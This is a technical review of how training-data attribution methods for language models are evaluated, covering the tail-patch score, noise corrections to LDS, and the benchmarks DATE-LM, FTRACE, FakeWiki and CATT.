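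Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch score to measure influence where retraining is impossible. It adds an example to the training instead of removing one:

1. Take the finished model and record the probability it gives to the answer a for the query q.
2. Take one training step on the method's top-ranked example, with the settings used in pretraining, and record the new probability.
3. Return to the finished model and repeat step 2 for each of the other top k examples (they used k = 10).
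4. Average the changes over the k examples, then over all queries.

For one query, the score is

TP = (1/k) Σ [ p(a | q; θ_f + Δθ(zᵢ)) − p(a | q; θ_f) ]

where the sum runs over the top k examples, θ_f stands for the finished model's parameters and Δθ(zᵢ) for the change made by one step on zᵢ.

The test assumes that the effect of one more training step on an example reflects what the example did during the original training. The vanishing gradients that Yu and colleagues describe can break this assumption. Once the model is confident of a fact, another step on the document that taught it barely changes the fact's probability, so a method gains almost nothing by correctly ranking that document first. Redundant documents cause the opposite error, since each may raise the probability even though the model would have learned the fact without any one of them. The tail-patch score measures the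 finished model's sensitivity, and it omits the control run that Wei and colleagues subtract in their version of further training.

A document can also score well for a poor reason. In one of Chang and colleagues' queries, the model is asked which language "Présent" is in and wrongly answers English. TrackStar's third-ranked passage is a web page that repeats the notice "this entry is only available in" followed by lists of languages, nearly always including English. Training on that page would probably make "English" a more likely answer to many questions. The page would still get a high tail-patch score, because the score does not measure what else the training step changes.

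Gradient-based methods have an advantage here because the test consists of a gradient step, and the dot product used by Grad-Dot and TracIn already approximates the effect of such a step. Still, the plain dot product achieved a tail-patch score of only 0.35% on the Wikipedia sentences. Scaling the gradients to equal length raised the score to 0.65%, a gain that Chang and colleagues attribute to reduced noise. The optimiser may also play a part, since it rescales gradients before it updates the model and the plain dot product does not include this rescaling.

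### Can the tail-patch score stand in for retraining?

In January 2026, Li and colleagues compared tail-patch scores with LDS on GPT2-small, using 232,585 training sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tested LoRIF, LoGra, EK-FAC, Grad-Dot and representation similarity. For LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the data and trained five models on each. They plotted one point for each combination of method and settings, and reported a "strong linear alignment" between the two scores. They give no correlation coefficient in the text, so it is hard to say how strong the alignment is.

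Representation similarity departed furthest from the trend. Li and colleagues suspect this is because it does not use gradients, so it does not select the examples that would change the parameters most in a tail-patch step. If they are right, part of the agreement among the other methods may come from what those methods share with the test.

The points are also less varied than their number suggests, because LoRIF is a compressed relative of LoGra and Li and colleagues ran both at several levels of compression. Heavier compression discards gradient information, which lowers LDS and can be expected to lower the tail-patch score too. A trend across such points is good evidence that the tail-patch score falls when a gradient method gets worse, but weaker evidence that it ranks different kinds of method correctly.

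Li and colleagues conclude that the tail-patch score can be a "faithful metric" for models too large for LDS. They used it on Olmo3-7B and on Apertus-70B, which is more than 500 times the size of GPT2-small. The table lists some of the GPT2-small results beside those for Olmo3-7B. For LoGra and LoRIF, it gives the best configuration on each model.

| Method | LDS on GPT2-small | Tail-patch score on Olmo3-7B |
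|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.144% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.058 | 0.411% |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 0.986% |

The methods rank in the same order on both measures, which is encouraging, but the gaps between them are very different. Grad-Dot's LDS is less than a fifth of LoGra's on the small model, while its tail-patch score is three quarters of LoGra's on the large one. The tail-patch score may favour Grad-Dot, or LoGra may suffer from the much coarser compression it needed on the larger model, and nobody can tell which without retraining Olmo3-7B.

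The test also changed with scale. The original settings were impractical for models trained with very large batches, so Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size by hand until the step had a visible effect without damaging the model. They trained on the top examples together in one step, eight for Olmo3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B, instead of one at a time. The queries were passages of held-out Wikipedia text for GPT2-small, but answers the models had written themselves for the larger two. A model usually gives its own answers a high probability, and a tail-patch step is least informative when the probability is already high. Attribution for both large models was also to fine-tuning data, so those results do not cover pretraining.

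A later version of the paper adds a check that retrains GPT2-small after removing training data. Li and colleagues trained on 1,024 sequences, deleted 50 of them one at a time, and averaged the results over 50 seeds. LoRIF's predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.397 with the real effects, compared with 0.365 for LoGra. This matches the order in the table, though LoRIF's lead is far smaller than its tail-patch lead on Olmo3-7B.

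The evidence therefore gives reasonable support for using the tail-patch score to choose between versions of a gradient-based method on a large model, for example to decide how much compression is acceptable. It gives little support for using the score to compare gradient-based methods with BM25 or representation similarity, because the GPT2-small comparison included only one method that doesn't use gradients, and that method departed furthest from the trend.

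## Why can two scores on the same metric not be compared?

Li and colleagues judged the tail-patch score by LDS, which makes sense only if LDS gives consistent results. It does when researchers use the same settings. Vary and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with EK-FAC on GPT-2 and got an LDS of 0.464, close to the original 0.468 ± 0.015. But the definition of LDS, a rank correlation between summed scores and the outputs of retrained models, leaves several settings open, and papers choose different ones. The table shows four examples. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a new attribution method. *RL-IF* (2026) adapts LDS to reinforcement learning, where the training examples are records of an agent's own actions.

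| Work | What a subset contains | Retraining behind a score |
|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | Usually half of the training examples | 100 subsets, with 5 to 100 models each, depending on the task |
| Kreer and colleagues, image test | 10% to 70% of the examples being scored | 100 subsets, one model each, in five separate runs |
| *RL-IF* | 4,096 records | 100 subsets, three seeds |
| *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, harder task | Three of twelve groups of data | All 220 possible subsets, two seeds |

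### Training noise lowers the score

Suppose a researcher trains R models on a subset S with different seeds and averages their outputs on the query. The average is

f̄(S) = F(S) + (ε₁ + … + ε_R)/R

where F(S) is the expected output and each ε is the training noise of one run. Vary and colleagues work out what this noise does to the Pearson correlation between the averaged outputs and a method's predictions. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The noise has a mean of zero on every subset and is independent of the predictions, so the covariance stays the same. The variance of the outputs, however, grows from σ_F² to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. With λ = σ_ε²/σ_F², the ratio of training noise to signal, this gives

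observed correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The signal is the variation in output caused by the choice of subset. Adding more subsets does not help, because each new one has its own noise.

For the median query, Vary and colleagues estimate λ at 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, a text classification task. The table shows the formula's results for a method whose noise-free correlation is 0.50.

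| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | WikiText-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A method with a noise-free correlation of 0.60 would score 0.29 on CIFAR-10 with one seed, so it would appear worse than the method with a noise-free correlation of 0.50 tested with five seeds. These figures are illustrative because they use the median query's λ and the Pearson correlation, while LDS averages Spearman correlations over many queries. For normally distributed data, switching to Spearman changes a correlation by less than 0.02.

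A likely reason for the large λ on CIFAR-10 is that those models start from random weights, while the BERT and GPT-2 models start from pretrained ones. If so, the seed count matters most for models trained from scratch.

The divisor is the same for every method tested on the same retrained models, so noise does not favour one method over another within an experiment. But noise does shrink the gaps between scores. With one seed on CIFAR-10, the gap of 0.10 between the two methods above becomes 0.05, which sampling error can more easily hide.

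Bae and colleagues used 100 seeds per subset for small regression models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for GPT-2, in each case as many as their compute allowed. They found that LDS improved with more seeds, as the formula predicts. Averaging the LDS over repeated experiments doesn't have this effect, because each score being averaged is too low. Kreer and colleagues did this, training one model per subset and averaging the LDS over five runs. At the CIFAR-10 noise level, a noise-free LDS of 0.50 would average about 0.24 this way, whereas averaging the outputs of five models per subset before computing the correlation would give 0.39.

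Vary and colleagues correct for the noise instead of averaging it away. They train R ≥ 2 models on each subset and estimate the noise variance σ_ε² from the spread between them. They then subtract σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs and recompute the correlation. For example, suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.7 across subsets and σ_ε² is 3.4. Noise accounts for 3.4/2 = 1.7 of that variance, which leaves 1.0 of signal, so an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0), or 0.49.

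The correction also needs fewer seeds, which leaves more subsets for the same number of retrainings. The paper's error bounds imply that halving the error takes about eight times as many retrainings with plain averaging, even with the best split between seeds and subsets, and about four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from two seeds had much less bias than the plain score from twenty.

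### Too few subsets, and ensembles of different sizes

LDS also comes out too low when the number of subsets M is small. The expected value of the Spearman correlation in a sample is

((M − 2)ρ + 3τ) / (M + 1)

where ρ is its true value and τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that the predictions put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33. The expected score is then 0.39 with four subsets, 0.47 with 32 and 0.48 with 100. At the customary 100 subsets this bias hardly matters. It matters for anyone who wants to save money by using fewer, and testing more queries does not remove it, since every query has the same kind of bias.

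Vary and colleagues remove the bias by estimating τ from the same data, a method that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. In their test of TRAK on CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction matched the accuracy of 96 without it, and four subsets had a typical error of 3.2%. They measured error against the LDS on all 300 of their subsets. However, they averaged the outputs over 40 seeds, so the four subsets still required 160 trained models. The gains were similar with five seeds per subset, but the reference then used the same five seeds and contained the same training noise.

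A third difference between papers lies in the attribution scores. These vary with the trained model they come from, and in methods such as TRAK with the random projection too. Averaging the scores of an ensemble of E models reduces this variation, and LDS rises approximately as

LDS of the ensemble = LDS with unlimited models / √(1 + c/E)

where c is the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores. If c is 1, a method that could reach 0.50 gets 0.35 with one model and 0.48 with ten.

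Noise in the attribution scores should be treated differently from training noise, although the formulas look alike. Training noise in the retrained models hides how good a method is, so it makes sense to correct for it. Noise in the attribution scores is a real defect, and it remains for anyone who has the compute for only one model. The one-model score is right for that user, because the ten-model score describes a procedure that needs more compute than they have.

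Two scores on the same metric can differ because the methods were run with different numbers of models. Kreer and colleagues ran TRAK on a single checkpoint and concede that more would probably have helped, so its poor score in their test is weak evidence about TRAK as Park and colleagues designed it. The number of models can also be unclear, because one "member" of a TRAK ensemble may combine ten or twenty models. Bae and colleagues report results for one model and for ten separately. Ensembles greatly improved TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE, the method they introduce. But when training had stopped early or had used two datasets in turn, SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods with ten.

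Large ensembles may not need testing. Vary and colleagues estimated c from the disagreement between two members and used it to predict the LDS of larger ensembles to within 0.008, although the noisier single-model version of TRAK needed five members for the estimate on CIFAR-10.

### How much do the corrections save?

To test the corrections, Vary and colleagues used large "retraining banks", collections of outputs from models trained on random halves of a dataset. The three main banks cover 28,000 trained models:

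| Bank | Trained models | Test queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 | 12,000 (300 subsets with 40 seeds each) | 2,000 |
| BERT fine-tuned on QNLI | 8,000 (400 subsets with 20 seeds each) | 2,000 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 | 8,000 (400 subsets with 20 seeds each) | 481 |

They have published the banks, so other researchers can compute LDS for a new method on these tasks without retraining on the subsets.

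The main saving is in the common protocol of five seeds per subset. Vary and colleagues used two seeds to estimate λ and the noise-free correlation, then calculated the score that five seeds would have given. This was as accurate as actually running five seeds and took two to five times fewer retrainings. They deliberately kept the bias of the five-seed score, so the result can be compared with those in older papers that used five seeds on the same task.

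The method assumes that every training run uses an independent seed. The WikiText-2 bank breaks this assumption because it uses the same seeds for all subsets. If a seed shifts the output equally on every subset, the shift cancels out of the correlation. Other effects of a shared seed may not cancel, and the paper's error bounds do not cover them. The conversion from Pearson to Spearman also assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. They were not quite normal on QNLI and WikiText-2, but the conversion's average error stayed below 0.006 in all 220 settings tested.

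The larger limitation is that all the banks use halves of the data and the largest model has 124 million parameters. A researcher with a different model or subset size needs a new estimate of λ.

### Subset size, and what counts as noise

A rough calculation with the same formula shows why subset size matters. If the effects of training examples are additive, the variance of the output between random subsets is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the share of the data in each subset. α(1 − α) is 0.25 for subsets that keep half the data and 0.0099 for subsets that keep 99%. If the training noise stays the same, λ grows about 25-fold, from 3.43 to roughly 87 on CIFAR-10. The method with a noise-free correlation of 0.50 would then score 0.12 with five seeds.

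When a single image is removed from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, the signal variance is 12,500 times smaller than when half are removed, and λ is about 43,000. Raising the score to 0.45 would take about 180,000 seeds per removal. The number may be lower, since models trained on more data may vary less, but no plausible adjustment makes the test practical.

This quantifies a problem that researchers had described for years. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) noted that estimating one leave-one-out effect to within a standard deviation of σ requires training on the order of 1/σ² models, so halving the error requires four times as many. Three studies published between 2021 and 2024, which Bae and colleagues cite, found the same noise in practice.

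Other early researchers blamed the methods. In 2020, Basu and colleagues called influence functions "fragile" in deep learning and reported larger errors when the network was deep or trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent attribution scores when only the order of the training data changed.

A third explanation is that the tests used the wrong target. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), Bae and colleagues showed earlier that practical influence functions can track how a model would respond if it had to stay near its trained state, rather than how it would respond to retraining. A low leave-one-out correlation from those years could therefore reflect noise, a poor method or a mismatched target, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

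Except when only one training example is removed, subset size seems to change the scores more than it changes how the methods rank. Bae and colleagues found that rankings typically stayed the same across subset sizes, so they reported most results only for subsets containing half the training data.

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed when they test MAGIC. This changes the target as well as the noise, because the method must now predict the quirks of that one run. Even a perfect predictor of average behaviour would miss those quirks and score below 1. MAGIC's 0.96 on CIFAR-10 is therefore not comparable to scores from tests that average over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would make it a method for predicting average behaviour.

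By contrast, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make the whole distribution of outputs the target. They find that some training examples drastically change this distribution without necessarily changing its mean. Suppose that without a certain document every training run gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, and that with it half of the runs give 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The document matters a great deal to anyone who uses one of those models. But the mean is 0.5 either way, so detecting the effect does not raise a method's LDS.

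### The output that the researcher measures

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of output can matter. It scores contributors, who each supply a group of images, instead of single examples. In one experiment, the researchers treated 20 classes of CIFAR images as 20 contributors, retrained an image generator on random halves of the classes, and then computed LDS for two measures of image quality. The Inception score is higher when generated images are recognisable and varied. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

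| Method | LDS for Inception score | LDS for FID |
|---|---|---|
| SurrogateSHAP | 0.797 | 0.512 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.483 | 0.348 |
| Shapley values from sparsified fine-tuning | 0.400 | −0.141 |
| TRAK | 0.241 | 0.128 |
| Average image similarity (CLIP) | −0.215 | 0.201 |

The apparent reversal in the last row probably comes from the two scales running in opposite directions. Better images raise one measure and lower the other, but image similarity gives each contributor the same score under both. The change in the third row is harder to explain this way. That method estimates Shapley values for the chosen measure, so the direction of the scale should not matter, yet it drops from third place to last. SurrogateSHAP, the paper's own method, stays first on both measures but loses more than a third of its score.

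These results show that "LDS on CIFAR" is an incomplete description of a result. They concern groups of images and properties of a whole collection of outputs, so they do not show that switching between, say, a classifier's margin and its loss would have effects this large.

### The settings of the attribution method

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly an attribution method's own settings affect its LDS. It tested influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGra on two image classifiers and GPT-2, with 50 retrained models for each experiment. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS, a gain that could easily be mistaken for the effect of a new and better method.

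Settings that worked well on one task did not work well on another. Attribution scores can be computed from a checkpoint saved at any point in training. The checkpoint from epoch 5 was the best choice for a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but a poor one for a ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR. Using later checkpoints sometimes lowered the LDS, although the theory behind most of the methods assumes a fully trained model. Wang and colleagues do not explain this.

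Settings also interact. In TRAK, a larger random projection keeps more of each gradient, yet Park and colleagues found that LDS fell when the projection grew too large. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the damping constant, which TRAK sets to zero by default. Larger projections bring the matrix that TRAK inverts closer to being singular, which amplifies small errors. With enough damping, the larger projections gave the higher LDS, so someone who varied one setting at a time would have drawn the wrong conclusion about projection size.

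According to Wang and colleagues, benchmarks mostly keep the settings from the papers that proposed the methods. A gap between two methods' scores may therefore reflect how well each method's default settings suit the task. Tuning every method on LDS would be fairer, but they think it takes too much compute. This is less of a problem for a benchmark, because researchers can reuse one set of retrained models for every setting. It remains a problem for anyone with a large model who lacks the compute to retrain that first set.

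For that situation they propose a way to choose the damping constant without retraining. They compute an indicator from the gradients and the approximate Hessian of the finished model:

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃), with t_k = gᵀ(F + δI)⁻ᵏ F g

where g is the gradient of the query's output, F the approximate Hessian, δ the damping constant and I the identity matrix. With little damping, the inverse magnifies the flattest directions of the loss surface far more than the others, and ξ is low. With very heavy damping it treats all directions nearly alike, and ξ approaches 1. Wang and colleagues pick the δ that brings the average ξ closest to 0.5. The theory gives only a sufficient condition for more damping to help, so the 0.5 is a rule of thumb, but it worked well across six combinations of dataset, model and projection size, often coming close to the best LDS. It also worked for TRAK, which the analysis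 did not cover. The other settings still have no such rule.

### Dataset size and training length

The ranking of methods can also change with the task. Kreer and colleagues propose the Bayesian influence function, which avoids the Hessian. It samples many sets of parameters near the trained ones and checks whether the losses on the training example and the query rise and fall together. On CIFAR-10, it scored slightly higher than EK-FAC when attributing to a small part of the dataset and slightly lower when attributing to a larger part, though the second difference was within the margin of error. All the methods scored higher on the smaller sets, so dataset size affects the LDS scores as well as the ranking.

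The ranking reversed more clearly on a language model. The Bayesian method had easily beaten a plain product of gradients on CIFAR-10. But on the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, it reached an LDS of 0.110 even after a wide search for good settings, while the gradient product reached 0.198 and EK-FAC 0.221. Kreer and colleagues attribute the Bayesian method's lower score to the difficulty of sampling parameters for language models, and they expect to close the gap.

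Training length can have a similar effect. In Bae and colleagues' main experiments, where the models were trained close to convergence, influence functions did better than TracIn. They did worse than TracIn on two tasks with partly corrupted data and only three epochs of training. This fits the theory, since influence functions assume that the model is at the minimum of its loss and TracIn does not.

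In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kreer and colleagues, the LDS also varied substantially between the five runs, and the scores of most methods rose and fell together. They conclude that either LDS is unreliable or influence functions fail to capture real counterfactual effects. A less drastic explanation could be training noise. Within a run, all the methods and all 10,000 queries share the same 100 retrained models, with one seed per subset, so an unlucky set of models can shift every score at once. Training with several seeds per subset would show how much of the variation comes from training noise.

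There is a further obstacle to comparing these scores with anyone else's. The standard LDS takes one query at a time and correlates predictions with outputs across subsets. The formula that Kreer and colleagues print takes one subset at a time and correlates across queries. An invented example with two queries and two subsets shows the difference:

| | Subset 1: real loss, prediction | Subset 2: real loss, prediction |
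|---|---|---|
| Query A | 3.0, 5 | 3.1, 4 |
| Query B | 0.5, 2 | 0.4, 3 |

For each query, the prediction and the loss change in opposite directions between the subsets, so the standard LDS is −1. Within each subset, query A has both the higher loss and the higher prediction, so the printed formula gives +1. It rewards a method for predicting which queries have high loss, even if the method is wrong about how the training data affect that loss. The formula may be a notation error, but if the experiments followed it, their scores measure something different from the LDS in other papers.

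## Do different tests agree on which method is best?

On GPT2-small, the tail-patch score and LDS rank gradient-based methods similarly. Downstream tests, which measure whether attribution scores help with a practical task, agree far less. The best method changes with the task, small additions to the training data, and the evaluator's definition of success.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests the same methods on three such tasks for language models: choosing training data, finding harmful training examples, and tracing facts. In each task, a method scores every training example against a few reference examples, which take the place of the query. A fixed rule then selects examples by score, and the benchmark either checks the selection directly or trains a model on it.

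Papers on data selection often add a step that makes the selected data more varied, but apply it only to their own method, which gives that method an unfair advantage. Jiao and colleagues remove this advantage by using the same selection rule, including this step, for every method.

The benchmark covers Grad-Dot, EK-FAC and several methods designed for language models. Gradient similarity is Grad-Dot with all gradients scaled to the same length. LESS also rescales the gradients as the Adam optimiser does during training. DataInf is a faster approximation of influence functions. MATES trains a small language model to predict how much one training step on an example would lower the loss on the reference set. The non-attribution baselines are BM25, text classifiers built for the task, and representation similarity. Representation similarity counts as a baseline in this benchmark because it does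 not estimate an example's effect on the model.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. EK-FAC and DataInf are missing because they needed too much memory and compute at this size.

| Method | Toxicity filtering | Toxicity filtering with safe look-alikes | Fact tracing (recall at 50) | MMLU score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 | 61.2 |
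| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 | 58.4 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 | 60.0 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 | – |
| BM25 | – | – | 0.313 | 59.5 |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 | – | – |
| Random selection | – | – | – | 60.2 |

### Harmful examples and safe look-alikes

To test toxicity filtering, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,000 harmless conversations mixed with fewer than 100 unsafe ones. The reference set contains 10 to 30 other unsafe examples. A good method ranks the unsafe training conversations first, and the score is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sources of unsafe data.

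The harder version adds 66 to 121 safe look-alikes, in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. They make up about 1% of the data but reduce representation similarity's score from 0.989 to 0.585. The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, barely changes. So representation similarity beats WildGuard on the easier version of the test but clearly loses to it on the harder one.

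A correct causal method should give look-alike refusals a negative score, because training on a refusal ought to make a harmful answer less likely. The methods' scores seem to depend mostly on the harmful request, which is present whether the model refuses or complies.

The test also differs from practical use because its reference examples come from the unsafe datasets, while someone tracing a harmful answer starts from what the model wrote. When Jiao and colleagues used harmful responses written by Pythia-1B as the reference, the score for LESS fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one dataset. That is about what a random ranking would score, since unsafe examples are 0.66% of the data there. On another dataset, the scores stayed at about ten times the chance level. The researchers say noisy gradients caused the drop, and they recommend using the datasets' own examples as a more stable target. This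 makes the benchmark easier to reproduce but leaves out the case in which people most need attribution.

### Choosing training data

In the fine-tuning task, each method chooses 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to improve Llama 3.1 8B on one target test. Gradient similarity, which had the highest recall in fact tracing, scored lower than random selection on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 58.4 after training on the examples chosen by gradient similarity, and 60.2 on average after training on random examples.

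Three random selections scored 59.4, 60.2 and 60.9 on MMLU, a spread of 1.5 points, and the benchmark gives only one result for each method. These results therefore don't distinguish BM25, LESS or representation similarity from random selection. Gradient similarity scored a full point below the worst random selection, which is more suggestive of a real difference. A variant of representation similarity that averages the activations over the whole text scored 62.4, above the best random selection. BM25 came first on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and last on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. But its GSM8K score of 60.2 was only 0.1 points above that of one random selection.

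In the pretraining task, the methods choose 100,000 of a million web documents for a model with 1 billion parameters. Jiao and colleagues train it on them for 200 steps and average its accuracy over seven tests. They do this from two checkpoints:

| Method | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
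| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Classifier of educational value | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

MATES goes from first place to last among the methods that beat random selection. But most of the gaps are tiny, and changing only the training seed can shift an average by about 0.1. The selection rule adds random noise to the scores for variety, and the table gives each method's result at the best of four noise levels. With a badly chosen level, some attribution methods did worse than random selection.

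The classifier's lead at the later checkpoint has a clearer explanation. Jiao and colleagues also tested an "oracle" version of MATES, which takes a real training step on an example and measures the change in performance on the reference set. It scored 50.36, below the classifier's 50.63, so better estimates of that one-step effect would probably not have closed the gap. The reference set was LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, while the final score comes from seven other tests. The result depends on the reference set as well as the attribution method, since a method could find exactly the documents that help with LAMBADA and still lose because LAMBADA is a poor guide to the other seven.

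### When retraining reverses the ranking

Jiao and colleagues also checked whether the methods can help make the model safer. Using the version without look-alikes, they deleted the 30 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. GPT-4o then rated the retrained model's answers to unsafe prompts. The table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that got the most harmful rating, with one column for each source of unsafe data.

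| Method used to choose deletions | Detection score | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nothing deleted) | – | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| LESS | 0.627 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |

LESS is the worst of the three methods at detection, but deleting the examples it picks gives the safest model on all three datasets. This could happen if some unsafe examples affect the model much more than others and LESS finds those first.

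The percentages are averages over five rounds of answers, not over retraining seeds, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Nearly all the examples that representation similarity ranked highest were unsafe, yet deleting them raised the JailbreakBench figure from 60% to 74%. Training noise is a more likely cause than a real effect of removing harmful data. If noise can produce a change of 14 points, LESS's leads of three to eight points over the next-best method mean little on their own. But LESS also had the lowest figure on every dataset for both smaller models, which is harder to explain by chance.

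### Why do fact-tracing benchmarks disagree about BM25?

On some benchmarks, BM25 beats every attribution method at finding the documents behind a fact, and on others it loses to most of them. The designs of four benchmarks help to explain why. The first is FTRACE, the 2022 dataset by Akyürek and colleagues that contains the Husain query. The second is the fact-tracing task in DATE-LM. The third is FakeWiki, which *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduced. The fourth is CATT, released in October 2026, for which Yu and colleagues invented the facts mentioned earlier.

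| Benchmark | Texts the model learns from | What the query shares with the correct texts | BM25 against gradient-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE, Wikipedia part | Real sentences | Usually the names in the fact | BM25 ahead |
| DATE-LM | Short facts, some with altered answers | Mainly the altered answer | Most gradient-based methods ahead on recall |
| FakeWiki | Invented articles | The topic, which wrong texts share too | Not compared |
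| CATT | Invented functions and sorting rules | A unique function name, or the properties in a rule | BM25 ahead, until a change of loss |

On the Wikipedia part of FTRACE, BM25 beat every attribution method that Akyürek and colleagues tested, even after they tuned the methods' main settings. On the synthetic part, the attribution methods were much more competitive, especially when the same fact appeared in different wordings.

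This suggests that BM25 depends on shared wording, and *FASTTRACK* (2024) tested that by paraphrasing the Wikipedia queries. BM25's precision and recall both fell sharply. In one example from the paper, the statement was that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25 ranked a supporting text first, but its second result contradicted the statement and its third was unrelated.

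DATE-LM removes the shared names. Jiao and colleagues chose 20 answers and replaced each with a fixed wrong answer in half of the relevant training examples. One altered example puts the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, in Canada. After training on such examples, the model also completes "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with Canada. That completion becomes a query, and the correct results are the training examples in which Canada replaced Italy. They share hardly any words with the query except the wrong answer, so BM25 has few matching words to rank them by.

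Differences between models cannot explain the contradiction, because Jiao and colleagues ran both benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B. On FTRACE, BM25 had a recall at 50 of 0.866 and gradient similarity had 0.257. On DATE-LM, BM25 had 0.313 and gradient similarity had 0.626. (Recall here is the share of the correct examples found in the top 50. Chang and colleagues used the same word for the share of queries with at least one correct result.)

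The researchers regard their design as the fairer comparison. It removes BM25's advantage, but it may give one to gradient-based methods. *FASTTRACK* suggests that examples with the same blanked-out word produce similar gradients, and the altered answer is what the query and the correct examples have in common. The results are also more mixed than the researchers' summary that attribution "consistently outperforms" the baselines. On Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 beat Grad-Dot on both recall and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). On Pythia-1B, BM25's MRR of 0.771 was slightly higher than those of Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC.

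FakeWiki makes it harder for a method to succeed by matching topics. Three language models wrote its 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier trained nine chat models on the articles and then asked the models questions about them. Paraphrases of an article count as correct results. "Anti-documents" do not, because they delete or change the facts that answer the questions, though they keep the article's subject, style and much of its wording. The questions also come in disguised forms, for instance inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text.

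The best of eleven search methods put a correct document in its top ten 55.7% of the time with plain questions and 12.0% with indirect ones. Disguising the question also changes which search works best. For Qwen3-8B's answers, the text-embedding model BGE scored 43.1% on plain questions when it searched with both the question and the answer, and 30.8% with the answer alone. When unrelated words replaced many of the words in the question, it scored 16.6% with both and 43.0% with the answer alone. A ranker that the researchers trained to match the models' answers with their source documents did best overall, with 77.2% on plain questions and 17.7% on indirect ones.

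FakeWiki doesn't settle the dispute over BM25, because its main comparison includes neither BM25 nor any gradient-based method. Its word-matching baseline, MinHash, scored about 0.1%, but MinHash estimates the share of word sequences that two texts have in common. That share is tiny for a short answer and a long article, even if both contain the same rare name, which BM25 would weight heavily.

FakeWiki also tests whether a document supports an answer, which the FakeWiki paper distinguishes from whether the document influenced it. The chat models trained on both the anti-documents and the real articles, so an anti-document could have influenced an answer and still count as a wrong result.

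### Repeated facts and decoys

CATT lets researchers vary the training data in a controlled way. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on two types of invented facts. In one task, a new function returns the same value for every number, so f2 always returns v2. In the other, a rule sorts objects into two queues by a single property. A suitcase might go to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise, whether or not it is heavy, torn or locked.

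The queries use wording that does not appear in the training documents. For a function, the query is "The output of f2(67) is", and the phrase "the output of" never appears in the documents, which are tutorials, test files, reference pages and similar texts. For a rule, the query describes a new object of the same type, such as a valise, with a combination of properties that the documents do not contain.

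The researchers then change N, the number of documents that teach each fact, and can add one decoy per document. A decoy is a single line in the form of the query, such as "The output of g2(67) is v2", that gives the right answer but concerns a different function. The score is recall at N, the share of a fact's N documents that appear in the top N. The table gives results for 50 functions, averaged over three training runs.

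| Method | N = 1 | N = 50 | N = 1, with decoys | N = 50, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, standard projection (4,000 numbers) | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, larger projection (126,976 numbers) | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
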